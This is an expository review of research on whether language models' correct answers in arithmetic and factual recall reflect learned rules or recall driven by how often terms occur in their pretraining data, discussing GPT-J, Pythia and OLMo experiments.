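# Training-data frequency as a confound in judging whether language models abstract

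## Two explanations of a correct answer: recall and a general rule

A large language model is a neural network trained on an enormous body of writing to predict text. Models answer more accurately when the numbers, names and tasks in a question were common in that writing. This makes test results hard to interpret, because a correct answer can come from a general rule the model has learned or from recall of text it has often seen.

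Suppose a model correctly answers "What is 24 times 18?" with 432 but gets "What is 23 times 18?" wrong. The two problems take about the same work on paper, but 24 occurs more often than 23 in the model's training data. (This example simplifies a pattern in average accuracy from Razeghi, Logan and colleagues' *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022).) The model may have learned to multiply, in which case its failure on 23 needs a separate explanation. Or "24 × 18 = 432", or something close to it, may have occurred often enough for the model to store it and answer without multiplying. *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026) raises the same two possibilities for mathematics problems that models sometimes answer correctly before writing out any reasoning. The model may have computed the answer internally, or the problem may have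 been in its training data.

### The training text and how to count it

Language models get most of their knowledge from pretraining, in which they repeatedly predict the next token (a word, piece of a word, or number) in a body of text called the pretraining corpus. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. This procedure does not in itself favour a rule over a stored sentence. Either one raises the probability of "432" after "24 × 18 =", but a rule also improves predictions for every other multiplication in the corpus.

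Evaluators often test a pretrained model with few-shot prompting, which places a few solved examples before the question and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. Two or four solved multiplication problems can show the model the format and the operation, but they are hardly enough to teach it to multiply, so the skill or the stored answer must come from pretraining.

Term frequency is the number of times a word, number or name occurs in the pretraining corpus. A co-occurrence count is the number of times two or more terms occur together, within a set window or in the same document. For the example above, one could count 24 alone, 24 near 18, or 24 near 432. The last comes closest to counting a stored answer. Counting also requires judgement about what a term is. In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) add up the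 counts for "U.S.A.", "United States" and other names of the same country.

These counts are very unequal. Words and names in natural text follow a Zipfian distribution, in which a few terms are extremely common and the great majority are rare. In the idealised form, a term's frequency is proportional to 1/*r*, where *r* is its rank, so the hundredth most common word occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. Chan and colleagues report that, in the corpus of OLMo 2, an openly documented family of models, "China" occurs 441 million times and "Luxembourg" 6.8 million times, a ratio of about 65 to one. An evaluator writing questions about countries would probably treat the two as interchangeable and introduce the skew into the test without noticing. The rarer terms are rare only by comparison, however. A model that fails on "Luxembourg" was still trained on millions of occurrences of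 it, and Razeghi and colleagues make the same point about the rarer numbers in their tests.

This counting requires access to the training corpus. OpenAI did not release the training text of GPT-3, the 2020 model that made few-shot prompting widely known, so research on frequency has relied on models whose developers published both the model and its training text. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released the Pile, about 800 gigabytes of English text from 22 sources, and trained the GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia models on it. The Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo models on the open corpus Dolma and later on its successors. Open corpora also allow more detailed checks. In *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect*, Prashanth, Deng and colleagues (2024) could use a public list of passages that Pythia reproduces, checked against the Pile, and Chan and colleagues could count how often each country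 had appeared up to each saved stage of training.

When a model's training data is private, general word-frequency scores can serve as a substitute. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) uses scores from a list compiled from web, Wikipedia and news text to compare open and closed models on equal terms. These scores indicate how common "France" is in English generally, but not how often 24 appeared near 432 in one company's corpus. The most capable commercial models of 2026 have private corpora, so the direct evidence on frequency comes from weaker models, some of them several years old, such as GPT-J.

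### Abstraction, recall and what lies between them

Abstraction means having a rule or relation that applies whatever terms fill it, including in instances never seen in training. A standard illustration comes from the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose account *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026) summarises. English speakers can form the past tense of a verb they have just heard for the first time by adding *-ed* to its stem, because the rule is defined for verb stems in general. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same idea in a test where the prompt gives two ABA sequences, with different random tokens for A and B, and the model has to complete a third. Because the tokens are arbitrary, the model can't get the answer from associations between them in the corpus.

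A rule of this kind is hard to detect from outside. Buder-Gröndahl, Guo and Asokan (2022), in *Do Transformers know symbolic rules, and would we know if they did?*, call a rule abstract if it does not refer to specific inputs, and give a toy case. "Map *a* to *a* and *b* to *b*" is tied to its inputs, while "map any input to itself" is abstract. On the letters *a* and *b* the two produce exactly the same behaviour. They also set out what an evaluator has to assume in order to get from success to a rule:

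- The task can be described by the rule.
- The model succeeds at the task.
- The model would fail at the task if it had not learned the rule.

The conclusion that the model has learned the rule depends on the last premise, which evaluators rarely argue for. That premise can be false, for example, when the model recalls a memorised answer.

Philosophers have a more radical version of the worry. Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, take it from Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein. Imagine someone who has only ever added numbers below 57, and define an operation "quus":

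*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y* if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum this person has ever done fits "quus" as well as it fits "plus", so their past sums do not settle whether 68 and 57 should give 125 or 5. Barman and colleagues conclude that accuracy on a finite set of new items is not sufficient evidence of a rule. That seems logically right, but no finite test of any system, including a human, could meet that standard. A test can still exclude particular alternatives to the rule, such as recall, which term frequency makes plausible.

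Memorised recall means producing an answer because that answer, or a near copy of it, was stored from training text. This definition depends on why the model gave the answer, whereas research on copyright and privacy usually uses a simpler criterion. Prashanth and colleagues, for example, count a passage as memorised if the model, given its first 32 tokens, reproduces the next 32 exactly. They point out that this is too broad, because a model can continue a list such as "23: 0xf1, 24: 0xf2, 25: 0xf3" by following the pattern, even if that list never appeared in training. They class such cases separately as reconstruction. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, make the same point about counting from 1 to 1,000. They add a thought experiment in which an English speaker and a German speaker both memorise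 a German paragraph. The German speaker can predict much of it from knowing the language and so relies less on rote memory, which suggests that recall is a matter of degree.

A model can answer a question correctly without recall or abstraction. Chan and colleagues consider the question of whether France or Brazil is larger. Brazil has about fifteen times the area, but France has about three times as many mentions in the OLMo 2 corpus (211.5 million against 67.3 million). A model that picks the more frequently mentioned country will wrongly answer "France", without recalling a sentence about the two areas or comparing them. The same shortcut gives the right answer for many other pairs, because larger countries tend to get more mentions (the correlation between the logarithms of area and frequency is 0.62). The shortcut is also a general rule, since it can be applied to any two names. Abstraction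 therefore has to mean having the rule that the question calls for, not just any general rule.

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) describes arithmetic in language models as a collection of shortcuts, a "bag of heuristics". When the prompt is "226 − 68 =", one unit in the network slightly raises the probability of every answer between 150 and 180. Other units respond when a number lies in a certain range. The model answers 158 because many units each raise that answer's probability a little. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) lists further types of unit that depend on remainders or on digit patterns. Each shortcut covers many problems, including ones absent from the corpus, so using it is not recall, but no single shortcut is subtraction either. Together, the shortcuts might look like subtraction within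 the range of numbers they cover and fail outside it.

Whether a model recalls an answer or applies a general rule has to be judged separately for each kind of answer, because the same model can do both. It might, for example, recall 12 × 12 and compute 24 × 18. Classical learning theory treated memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, as *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026) recounts, but more recent theoretical work shows that one network can store facts and learn rules at the same time.

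### When frequency is a confound

A confound is a factor that varies with the one being tested and could explain the result instead. If coffee drinkers get more lung cancer, smoking is a likely confound, because coffee drinkers may smoke more and smoking causes cancer whether or not a person drinks coffee. In a study of whether smoking causes cancer, tar in the lungs is a step between the two rather than a confound, so holding it constant would hide the effect under study.

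In *On the definition of a confounder*, VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013) propose that a confounder is any member of a minimal sufficient set of background variables, provided that the factor under test, *A*, does not affect it. A set is sufficient if, among cases that agree on all its variables, *Y*ₐ is independent of *A*, where *Y*ₐ is the value the result *Y* would have had if *A* had been *a*. It is minimal if dropping any variable would make it insufficient. The older definition required only that a confounder be associated with both *A* and *Y*. This is too weak, because adjusting for some such variables introduces bias where there was none.

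In the evaluation of a language model, *A* is whether the model applies the rule to an item and *Y* is whether the answer is correct. Term frequency is a property of the corpus, so *A* cannot affect it. Frequency confounds the inference from correct answers to use of the rule if it varies with *A* and also changes *Y* by a path that bypasses the rule. Frequency could raise accuracy by three routes, which differ in whether they bypass the rule.

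A model can answer 24 × 18 correctly by recalling a stored product. The more often 24 occurs in the training data, the more often it is likely to occur next to 18 and 432, and the more likely the model is to store the product. If the model recalls 432 without multiplying, frequency rather than abstraction explains the correct answer. A shortcut that favours familiar terms can also give the right answer without the rule, when the familiar term happens to be right.

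A model can also represent a term better if the term is frequent in its training data. The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and training refines that list as the token appears in text. Razeghi and colleagues tested only common numbers, partly because they expected models to represent those reliably. A model with a sound multiplication rule but a poor representation of 23 could apply the rule to both 23 and 24 and still be less accurate on 23. The higher accuracy on 24 is not evidence for or against the rule. Buder-Gröndahl and colleagues note that a model can treat different inputs alike merely because their embeddings are similar, without using an abstract rule.

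Practice is the remaining way frequency could affect accuracy. A common number appears in more worked multiplications, so training has more chances to adjust whatever part of the network multiplies. Ghosh and colleagues describe a related effect in artificial languages. Strings that are frequently generated by the grammar share more of its rules with other strings, so a model can learn their structure from those other strings even if the frequent ones are missing from the training set. If practice on 24 improves a procedure that also serves 23, frequency is helping to build the abstraction and is not a rival explanation. But if the improvement carried over completely, accuracy would rise equally on both numbers. If practice produces a gap, some of the improvement is specific to 24, and the model has something closer to "map *a* to *a*" than to "map any input to itself". There is disagreement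 about how much of this specificity is compatible with having a genuine rule.

Alternatively, frequency may have no effect at all, and some common cause may make a term both frequent and easy. People write small and round numbers more often than awkward ones, and products of small and round numbers are easier to work out. Even 24 and 23 are not perfectly matched, since 24 has small factors and 23 is prime. Item difficulty would then confound a different inference, that a term's frequency in the corpus causes the model's accuracy on it. Razeghi and colleagues make no causal claim and allow that confounders may remain in their data. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022) raise the same concern about correlational evidence in general in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*. The direct remedy would be to retrain the model on a corpus with altered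 counts and see whether its answers change, but they consider this highly impractical for large models. Removing enough mentions of 24 should lower accuracy on 24 under any of the three routes, but would leave it unchanged if a common cause were the whole explanation.

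## Arithmetic accuracy and how often the numbers occur

The main evidence that term frequency matters in arithmetic comes from a 2022 experiment by Razeghi and colleagues. They tested GPT-J-6B and two smaller models, GPT-Neo-1.3B and GPT-Neo-2.7B, all trained on the Pile.

### The performance gap in GPT-J

The researchers counted every whole number of up to six digits in the Pile, and treated two or more terms as occurring together if they fell within a window of five words. They then wrote questions for eleven tasks. Two are plain arithmetic, such as "What is 23 times 18?" or "What is 23 plus 18?". Two more replace the operation with "#", so the model must infer from solved examples whether to add or multiply. The other seven ask the model to convert units of time, such as hours to minutes or decades to years. Each arithmetic task has 5,000 questions, which pair about a hundred first operands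 below 100 with second operands from 1 to 50. The conversion tasks have only 79 or 100 questions each. Each prompt contained 0, 2, 4, 8 or 16 solved examples, and the researchers averaged the results over five random choices of examples.

To compute the performance gap for multiplication, they take each first operand, say 23, and record two numbers: its term frequency and the model's average accuracy on all questions that begin with it. Call the set of these pairs Ω. The gap is then

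Δ(Ω) = Acc(Ω_>90%) − Acc(Ω_<10%)

where Ω_>90% is the most frequent tenth of the set, Ω_<10% is the least frequent tenth, and Acc is average accuracy. With a hundred first operands, each tenth contains ten numbers. The same formula works with co-occurrence counts, either of the two operands (23 near 18) or of the first operand and the correct answer (23 near 414). The table gives some of the results for GPT-J.

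| Task | Solved examples | Accuracy (%) | Gap by first operand (points) | Gap by both operands (points) | Gap by first operand and answer (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9 | 77.6 | 79.3 | 89.9 |
| Multiplication | 16 | 40.9 | 73.3 | 77.7 | 82.6 |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2 | 16.8 | 21.7 | 21.9 |
| Addition | 16 | 88.6 | 16.4 | 27.3 | 31.0 |
| Multiplication with "#" | 2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 13.7 | 14.2 |
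| Multiplication with "#" | 16 | 11.0 | 39.6 | 38.7 | 42.6 |
| Addition with "#" | 2 | 7.8 | 18.1 | 25.3 | 28.3 |
| Addition with "#" | 16 | 26.2 | 38.5 | 47.2 | 49.9 |

GPT-J's multiplication accuracy was 77.6 percentage points higher for the ten most frequent numbers than for the ten least frequent. It therefore answered at least 77.6% of questions correctly for the most frequent numbers and at most 22.4% for the least frequent, so its average accuracy of 35.9% does not represent its performance on either group.

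The gap is larger still, at 89.9 points, when the researchers sort by how often the first operand occurs near the answer. The increase suggests stored products, though some of it may come from the sorting itself. Sorting by first operand alone keeps all the questions about 23 together, from 23 × 1 to 23 × 50, which mixes easy questions with hard ones. When the answer is included, each question is ranked separately, so the sorting can divide easy questions from hard ones more cleanly, whatever makes them easy.

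Razeghi and colleagues also report that the gap generally grows as the prompt contains more examples, which they take as a further hint that the model relies on patterns from its training data. The "#" tasks fit this trend well, but in plain multiplication the gap by first operand was slightly smaller with sixteen examples than with two.

Most conversions between units of time also show large gaps. With sixteen examples, GPT-J converted minutes to seconds with 58.4% accuracy and a gap of 82.7 points. The gap here is based on how often the number occurs near the unit. These figures are less reliable than those for arithmetic because a tenth of the hundred questions is only ten. The exception is converting decades to years, where accuracy rose from 76.5% with two examples to 99.6% with eight. The gap fell from 38.8 points to zero and remained zero with sixteen examples.

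Some of that fall follows from how the gap is calculated. If a model answers a fraction *a* of all questions correctly, its gap cannot exceed the smaller of 10*a* and 10(1 − *a*), because each tenth contains only a tenth of the questions. A model with 99% accuracy therefore has a gap of at most ten points, even if all its errors involve the rarest numbers. A model that always fails has no gap. A small gap is therefore informative only when accuracy is neither very high nor very low.

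### What Razeghi and colleagues conclude

Their central claim is that few-shot results on arithmetic are hard to interpret without examining the pretraining corpus, and that nobody should claim a model reasons before showing that its accuracy is robust to the effects of pretraining. OpenAI had checked GPT-3's tests for long passages shared with its training text, but such a check cannot detect the effect found in GPT-J, whose accuracy varied with how often single numbers appeared in its training data.

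The paper makes no causal claim, and it says that a gap of zero may be necessary to show reasoning but would probably not be sufficient. Elsewhere it is less cautious, describing the multiplication results as suggesting a strong effect of frequency on the model's ability to multiply and treating a large gap as a sign that the model "does not generalize appropriately". That reading assumes that a model that had learned the rule would do about equally well on 23 and 24 and, more doubtfully, that nothing else makes questions about frequent numbers easier.

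### Small numbers, long products and split tokens

Small numbers tend to occur more often than large ones. *Pretraining Numerical Frequency and Number-Line in Language Models* (Awad, Elshehaby and colleagues, 2026) counted the integers from 0 to 10,000 in four documented corpora and fitted a power law, count(*N*) ∝ *N*^α, in which a more negative α means that large numbers are rarer. *Benford's Curse* (Shao, Lu and Yang, 2025) found a similar skew among digits in the corpus of OLMo 2. The skew closely follows Benford's law, under which a number begins with the digit *d* with probability log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*), so about 30% of numbers begin with 1 and fewer than 5% with 9.

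The ten most frequent numbers below 100 are therefore likely to include many of the single digits and probably 10, while the least frequent are likely to be large numbers that aren't round, such as 87. Razeghi and colleagues paired every first operand with the same range of second operands, so the second operands can't explain the accuracy gap between frequent and rare first operands. They did not match the first operands by size or roundness, so the 77.6-point gap combines any effect of frequency with differences in how difficult the sums are.

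Results for 23 and 24 are some evidence that the size of the numbers does not fully explain the differences in accuracy. The two are neighbours and their products have almost the same lengths, yet GPT-J's average accuracy differed by more than 20 points between them. But this is one imperfectly matched pair, which the researchers chose as an illustration. A convincing test would need many pairs matched by magnitude.

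Product length is a related problem, because a longer answer gives the model more chances to make a mistake, and the products in the multiplication task run from one digit to four (the largest, 99 × 50, is 4,950). Addition is a better test in this respect because no sum exceeds 149. Its gap was still 16.8 points with two examples, which is hard to attribute to answer length, although adding 1 or 2 is still easier than adding two larger numbers and carrying a digit.

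Tokenisation could also affect accuracy. A tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens for the model, may keep one number whole and split another. Singh and Strouse (2024) found that a frontier model's arithmetic accuracy depends on how the tokeniser divides numbers. *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) treats tokenisation and term frequency as separate confounds in any comparison of numerical answers.

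GPT-J's tokeniser, like Pythia's, keeps numbers up to about 520 whole, according to Nikankin and colleagues. The operands in the arithmetic tasks are all below 100 and the sums are all below 150, so uneven splitting cannot explain the addition gap. Some products, however, exceed the limit, and the model may have to produce those in two pieces. When the second operand runs from 1 to 50, every product of 10 stays within the limit, but only the first 21 products of 24 and the first five of 90 do. Large first operands therefore lead to split answers more often, and they also tend to be rarer.

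The design therefore rules out uneven splitting of the operands, and it makes answer length an unlikely cause of the addition gap. It does not show how much of the multiplication gap comes from the numbers' size or roundness, from longer products or from the splitting of those products. The decade-to-year task weakly suggests that such difficulty matters, because adding a zero is about equally easy for every number and the gap disappeared there. But accuracy had also reached its ceiling, and Razeghi and colleagues say they may have counted the wrong thing for this task. With two examples, even this easy conversion had a gap of 38.8 points.

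### The gap during training

The Pythia models let researchers see when the gap appears during training. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) trained models of eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, and saved 154 checkpoints (copies of the model at different stages of training) for each. They repeated the addition and multiplication tasks on the versions trained on a deduplicated Pile, and counted each number only in the text the model had processed by that checkpoint. They also chose solved examples whose digits differed from the first operand under test.

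For the largest model, with four solved examples, the multiplication gap grew from 13.2 points at step 13,000 to 47.0 at step 65,000 and 75.6 at the end of training, step 143,000. The gap for the 2.8-billion-parameter model grew from 12.6 to 66.0. It grew much less for the small models, from 7.8 to 12.8 at one billion parameters and from 2.8 to 8.6 at 160 million.

Biderman and colleagues describe the link between frequency and accuracy as emergent in larger models, with a "significant phase change" after 65,000 steps. Their multiplication figures look more gradual, since the largest model's accuracy gap between common and rare numbers had already passed 29 points by step 39,000. The small gaps in models below one billion parameters are not evidence that those models treat numbers equally, because they rarely answered correctly at all and so had little room to do worse on rare numbers.

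Models of every size were trained on the same text, so differences in data cannot explain why the larger ones have larger gaps. This improves on comparing GPT-J with GPT-Neo, but the experiment does not separate frequency from difficulty. A number that is common in the whole corpus is likely to be common in its first half too, so the ranking of the numbers probably changed little between checkpoints. A model that learned easy products first and hard ones later would also have a widening gap midway through training, even if frequency had no effect.

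The size of the gap also depends on the prompt. At the end of training, the 2.8-billion-parameter model had a gap of 66.0 points with four examples in the prompt and 4.0 points with none, although its corpus and parameters were the same in both tests. A gap measured with one prompt is therefore a poor estimate of how much the model depends on frequency in general.

In a separate experiment on gender bias, Biderman and colleagues replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last 7% of training, retrained on the changed data, and found less stereotyped behaviour. They did not change the data and retrain in their multiplication experiment.

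### How the models do the arithmetic

Studying the inner workings of models is another way to tell recall from calculation. The account of arithmetic as a bag of heuristics applies directly here because Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model, as well as two newer Llama 3 models. To find which components matter, they ran a model on one problem, replaced one component's output with its output on a different problem, and measured how much the probabilities of the two answers shifted. In Llama3-8B, for which they report most of their detailed results, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, 1.5% of the total, were enough to do the arithmetic. The researchers could match 91% of these units to a recognisable heuristic.

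They then switched off all the units of one heuristic at a time. Accuracy on problems the heuristic applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. Damage to a table of stored answers would remove the answers to particular sums, but here it weakened whole families of problems, such as those with an even first operand. Memorised recall therefore seems a poor general explanation for the problems they tested, which had operands only up to 300 and answers that fit in one token. The finding does not cover larger products in GPT-J and Pythia.

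Heuristics of this kind could still produce a performance gap. Nikankin and colleagues found that Llama3-8B's wrong answers involved more relevant heuristics on average than its right ones, but in the wrong answers the heuristics together raised the probability of the correct answer slightly less. If seeing numbers more often in training strengthens these contributions, common numbers would benefit most. The heuristics in Pythia also built up gradually over training, which would fit the gradual widening of its gap. This explanation is speculative until someone compares the strength of the contributions with how often the numbers occur in the training data. The public Pythia checkpoints and the Pile would allow that comparison.

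Llama 3, Phi 4 and OLMo 2 models represent the integers from 0 to 999 well, whether common or rare, so poor embeddings probably don't explain errors on the rare ones. In *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers*, Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2025) trained a probe, a small separate function, to read a number's value from its embedding, and tested it on numbers left out of its training. Earlier probes, designed for embeddings that lie roughly along a line, had read them badly. A probe designed for wave-like patterns was almost perfectly accurate on nearly every model. The exception was OLMo 2 32B, which does not use the wave-like pattern but is still good at arithmetic.

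The few bad embeddings cause errors. In the smallest Llama 3 model, the probe misread 0, 4, 977 and 999. When Kadlčík and colleagues adjusted those four embeddings to fit the general pattern, the error rate fell from 17.6% to 13.0% on additions involving them and from 8.5% to 7.7% on multiplications. This is an actual intervention, though a very small one. It gives little support to the idea that rarity spoils an embedding, because 0 and 4 are surely among the most common numbers in any corpus. The share of all errors that involved a misread number varied widely, from none for subtraction in Llama 3 8B to 41% for addition in OLMo 2 13B.

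Corpus counts may still affect how a model arranges numbers relative to each other. Awad and colleagues took nine models trained on their four corpora, projected each network's internal activity for different numbers onto a single line, and measured how tightly the large numbers crowd together. Large numbers were less crowded in models whose corpora contained relatively more of them, and models with less crowding were better at judging which of two numbers is larger. This is consistent with the accurate embeddings, since numbers can lie close together and still be distinguishable. The researchers call their evidence correlational, and it is limited because four corpora provide only four values of α.

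Frequency can affect accuracy more directly by biasing models toward common digits in their answers. Shao and colleagues built seven sets of numerical problems whose correct answers together contain each digit equally often, and gave them to six open models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. The models produced too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up over 12% of the digits where 10% would have been correct, and the first wrong digit in an incorrect answer was even more likely to be small. When a model with this bias is uncertain, it will be right more often if the correct answer contains small digits, whether or not it has learned the operation.

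Shao and colleagues traced the bias to a small group of units in the later layers, and removing these units corrected some of the errors. They present this as causal evidence that digit frequencies in the corpus affect what models do. The result establishes that the units contribute to the bias, but not that the corpus produced them. The digit counts also came from OLMo 2's corpus, and the models they tested were not trained on it.

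The best way to control for difficulty may be to keep the problem the same and change how it is written. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same 2,000 additions and subtractions in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian. Number size and carrying are the same in all four versions, so they cannot explain the drop.

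The researchers also identified the 1% of units that contributed most to each format, which they call its circuit. Models whose English circuit overlapped more with their digit circuit did better in English (a correlation of 0.75 across the 13 models). Individual models also rarely solved a problem written in words unless it engaged the digit circuit. This suggests that the models have a procedure for addition that works for many numbers but depends on the notation, so it is not fully abstract. Sums in digits must be far more common in training text than sums in Italian words, so frequency is a natural explanation. However, de Varda and colleagues did not test this explanation against corpus counts, and the tokeniser also divides number words differently from digits.

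### Newer models

No one appears to have published a repeat of the performance-gap experiment on a model released in 2025 or 2026. The *Technical Manual*, from September 2026, still bases its warning about frequency on the 2022 result. *Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026), a survey of basic numerical errors, lists the distribution of numbers in pretraining data as one of four root causes, along with tokenisation, the way models encode position, and irregular embeddings.

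On simple sums, the gap must be small in several models from 2024 and early 2025. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports accuracies of 98.5% to 100% on simple addition and subtraction for Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2. Kadlčík and colleagues measured an error rate of 0.24% for Llama 3 8B on sums of two numbers below 500. By the bound above, its gap by first operand on that task cannot exceed 2.4 points, compared with the 16.8 points Razeghi and colleagues found for GPT-J on an easier task. Frequency may still matter, since the remaining errors could all involve rare numbers, and a test this easy would barely detect them.

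Harder problems leave more room for a gap in accuracy between common and rare numbers. The 13 models in the study of number formats, which include Qwen-3 and OLMo-3, still missed about one problem in eight at the median when adding and subtracting two or three numbers in digits. That accuracy is compatible with a gap of any size up to 100 points. Researchers also have better tools for measuring the gap than they did in 2022. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) describes adding artificial tasks to OLMo's training data at set frequencies, with the addition of two numbers below 100 as a natural task for comparison. The same approach could vary how often a single number appears without changing its arithmetic. The size of the effect in current models will remain unknown until someone measures it with problems hard enough to produce errors and numbers matched for difficulty.

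## Factual recall and how many documents state the fact

It is hard to say how much a model's accuracy in arithmetic should depend on having seen particular numbers, but facts are simpler. No rule leads from "Dante" to "Florence", so a model can normally say correctly where Dante was born only if its training text contained that information and the model stored it. Recall is the right way to answer such a question, and accuracy should rise with the number of times the fact appeared. Facts therefore provide a comparison case in which a frequency effect does not indicate that the model answered in the wrong way.

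The training procedure also gives a reason to expect the effect. In *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) survey research on the "long tail", the many facts that each appear rarely. They explain that the expected training update from a fact is proportional to its share of the corpus. Later updates from more common text can then overwrite what the model learned about a rare fact.

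### Counting relevant documents

The main evidence comes from *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers took short factual questions from two standard collections, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, and counted the documents from which a model could have learned each answer. To find these documents, they used entity linking, in which a program matches each name in a text to an entry in a database of people, places and things. A plain text search would miss many documents, because one may call the poet "Dante" and another "Alighieri". They ran the program on 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora, including the Pile and C4, a filtered collection of web pages.

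They linked the questions and answers in the same way. The answer entity is the most common entity among the accepted answers, and the question entity is the entity in the question that appears most often with the answer entity in the corpus. A relevant document contains both. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", it is any document that mentions Dante and Florence. They dropped questions with no relevant documents, since a count of zero was probably a linking error. This is sensible data cleaning, but it also discards any question that a model could answer only by inference.

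A document can mention Dante and Florence without stating that he was born there. To see how often this happens, Kandpal and colleagues read one relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. They found that 33% of the documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some relevant information. Their reported precision of about 60% includes both groups. If the share of documents that contain the answer is the same for rare and common facts, every count is too high by the same factor and the trend is unaffected. But that share could well be lower for famous pairs, which appear together for many reasons.

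BLOOM is a family of multilingual models with up to 176 billion parameters, trained on a public corpus. On TriviaQA, with four solved examples in the prompt, the largest BLOOM model's accuracy rose from 25% to above 55% as the number of relevant documents went from 10 to 10,000. The GPT-Neo models showed the same trend, and so did both families on Natural Questions. On questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the largest BLOOM model was over four times as accurate as the smallest, which has 560 million parameters.

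The researchers also tried simpler counts, of documents that mention the question entity or the answer entity alone. Both correlated with accuracy overall, but not among questions whose two entities appear together in fewer than five documents. A subject's fame apparently doesn't help a model recall an obscure fact about it. Term frequency therefore seems to predict factual accuracy mainly because common entities appear alongside more other entities. In arithmetic, too, the gap in GPT-J was widest for counts that included the answer.

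### Are questions about rare facts harder?

Kandpal and colleagues used human answers to Natural Questions to test whether models do badly on rare facts because the questions are harder in some other way. Five annotators had labelled each question, so the researchers marked one annotator's answer against the other four. People were most accurate on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the opposite of the models' trend.

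But the annotators could see the Wikipedia text that contained the answer, so their accuracy measures how easy the answer is to find on a page, not how hard the fact is to remember. The researchers' explanation is that articles on rare entities are shorter and questions about them are more likely to be simple. GPT-Neo models also did better on rarer facts when the prompt included the paragraph with the answer. The comparison with humans makes it unlikely that the rare questions are ambiguous or badly worded, but it doesn't show whether rare facts are harder for models to store. For example, Badhe and colleagues describe how tokenisers split rare names into many fragments, which could make those names harder to learn and to produce. Testing people without the text would not settle this either, because people also encounter rare facts less often.

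### Removing the documents and retraining

A more direct test is to delete the documents and train the model again, as Kandpal and colleagues did with a model of 4.8 billion parameters trained on C4. They grouped TriviaQA questions by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100 and so on), sampled 100 questions from each group, and deleted every document relevant to those questions, about 30% of the corpus. They then trained a second model from scratch on what remained. It did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, while both models did about equally poorly on questions that had few.

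The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse overall. The researchers say they accounted for this by looking only at questions whose documents they had deleted, but a shorter run would lower accuracy on those questions too. Training a third model on a random 70% of C4 would have shown how much the shorter run lowered accuracy. Since they describe the overall decline as slight, it probably does not explain the large drop on well-documented facts.

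Removing many documents also alters the corpus's word frequencies and mix of subject matter, as Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rewriting History*. In their own experiment, they made smaller changes partway through training. They tested OLMo 2 models with one billion and seven billion parameters on facts such as "The capital city of Greece is Athens". The model had to rank the correct answer above other candidates.

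The design depends on knowing when a model learns a fact. The researchers looked for facts that the model first got right at one checkpoint and kept getting right until a much later one. They went back to the previous checkpoint and changed the training text between the two checkpoints. To suppress a fact, they replaced every document that mentioned both its subject and its object with an unrelated document, almost always of exactly the same length. They resumed training with the same settings and the remaining documents in the same order, for 500 steps with the smaller model and 150 with the larger. They ran each condition five times because even identical runs gave slightly different results.

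These swaps replaced between 0.5% and 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy on the target facts fell but stayed 30.7 to 66.5 percentage points above a baseline that always picks the most common answer for the relation. Learning was suppressed completely only when every document that mentioned either the subject or the object was replaced, which amounted to 17.3% to 43.7% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed.

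In the opposite experiment, Nadkarni and colleagues found documents in the next stretch of training that mentioned both entities and moved them earlier. The model then learned more of the facts early, though not all of them.

Several things could explain why removing co-occurrences left so much learning intact:

- The model had already trained on earlier documents that mention both entities, which may have brought it close to the right answer.
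- It may combine documents, one connecting the subject to some third entity and another connecting that entity to the object.
- The researchers searched for exact names, so they would miss a document that uses a different name for either entity.
- Some of the facts are easy to guess. The test set includes "Ferrari 365 is a product of Ferrari".

Documents that mention only one of the two entities seem to contribute to learning the fact, but the experiment does not show how. Removing them made a further difference, which earlier documents alone can't explain. General damage from replacing so much text is also an unlikely explanation, because other facts were unaffected.

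The researchers also replaced the deleted documents with others that express the same relation between different entities, such as other countries and their capitals. This lowered accuracy about as much as replacing them with unrelated text did, as one would expect if the model has to store each fact separately.

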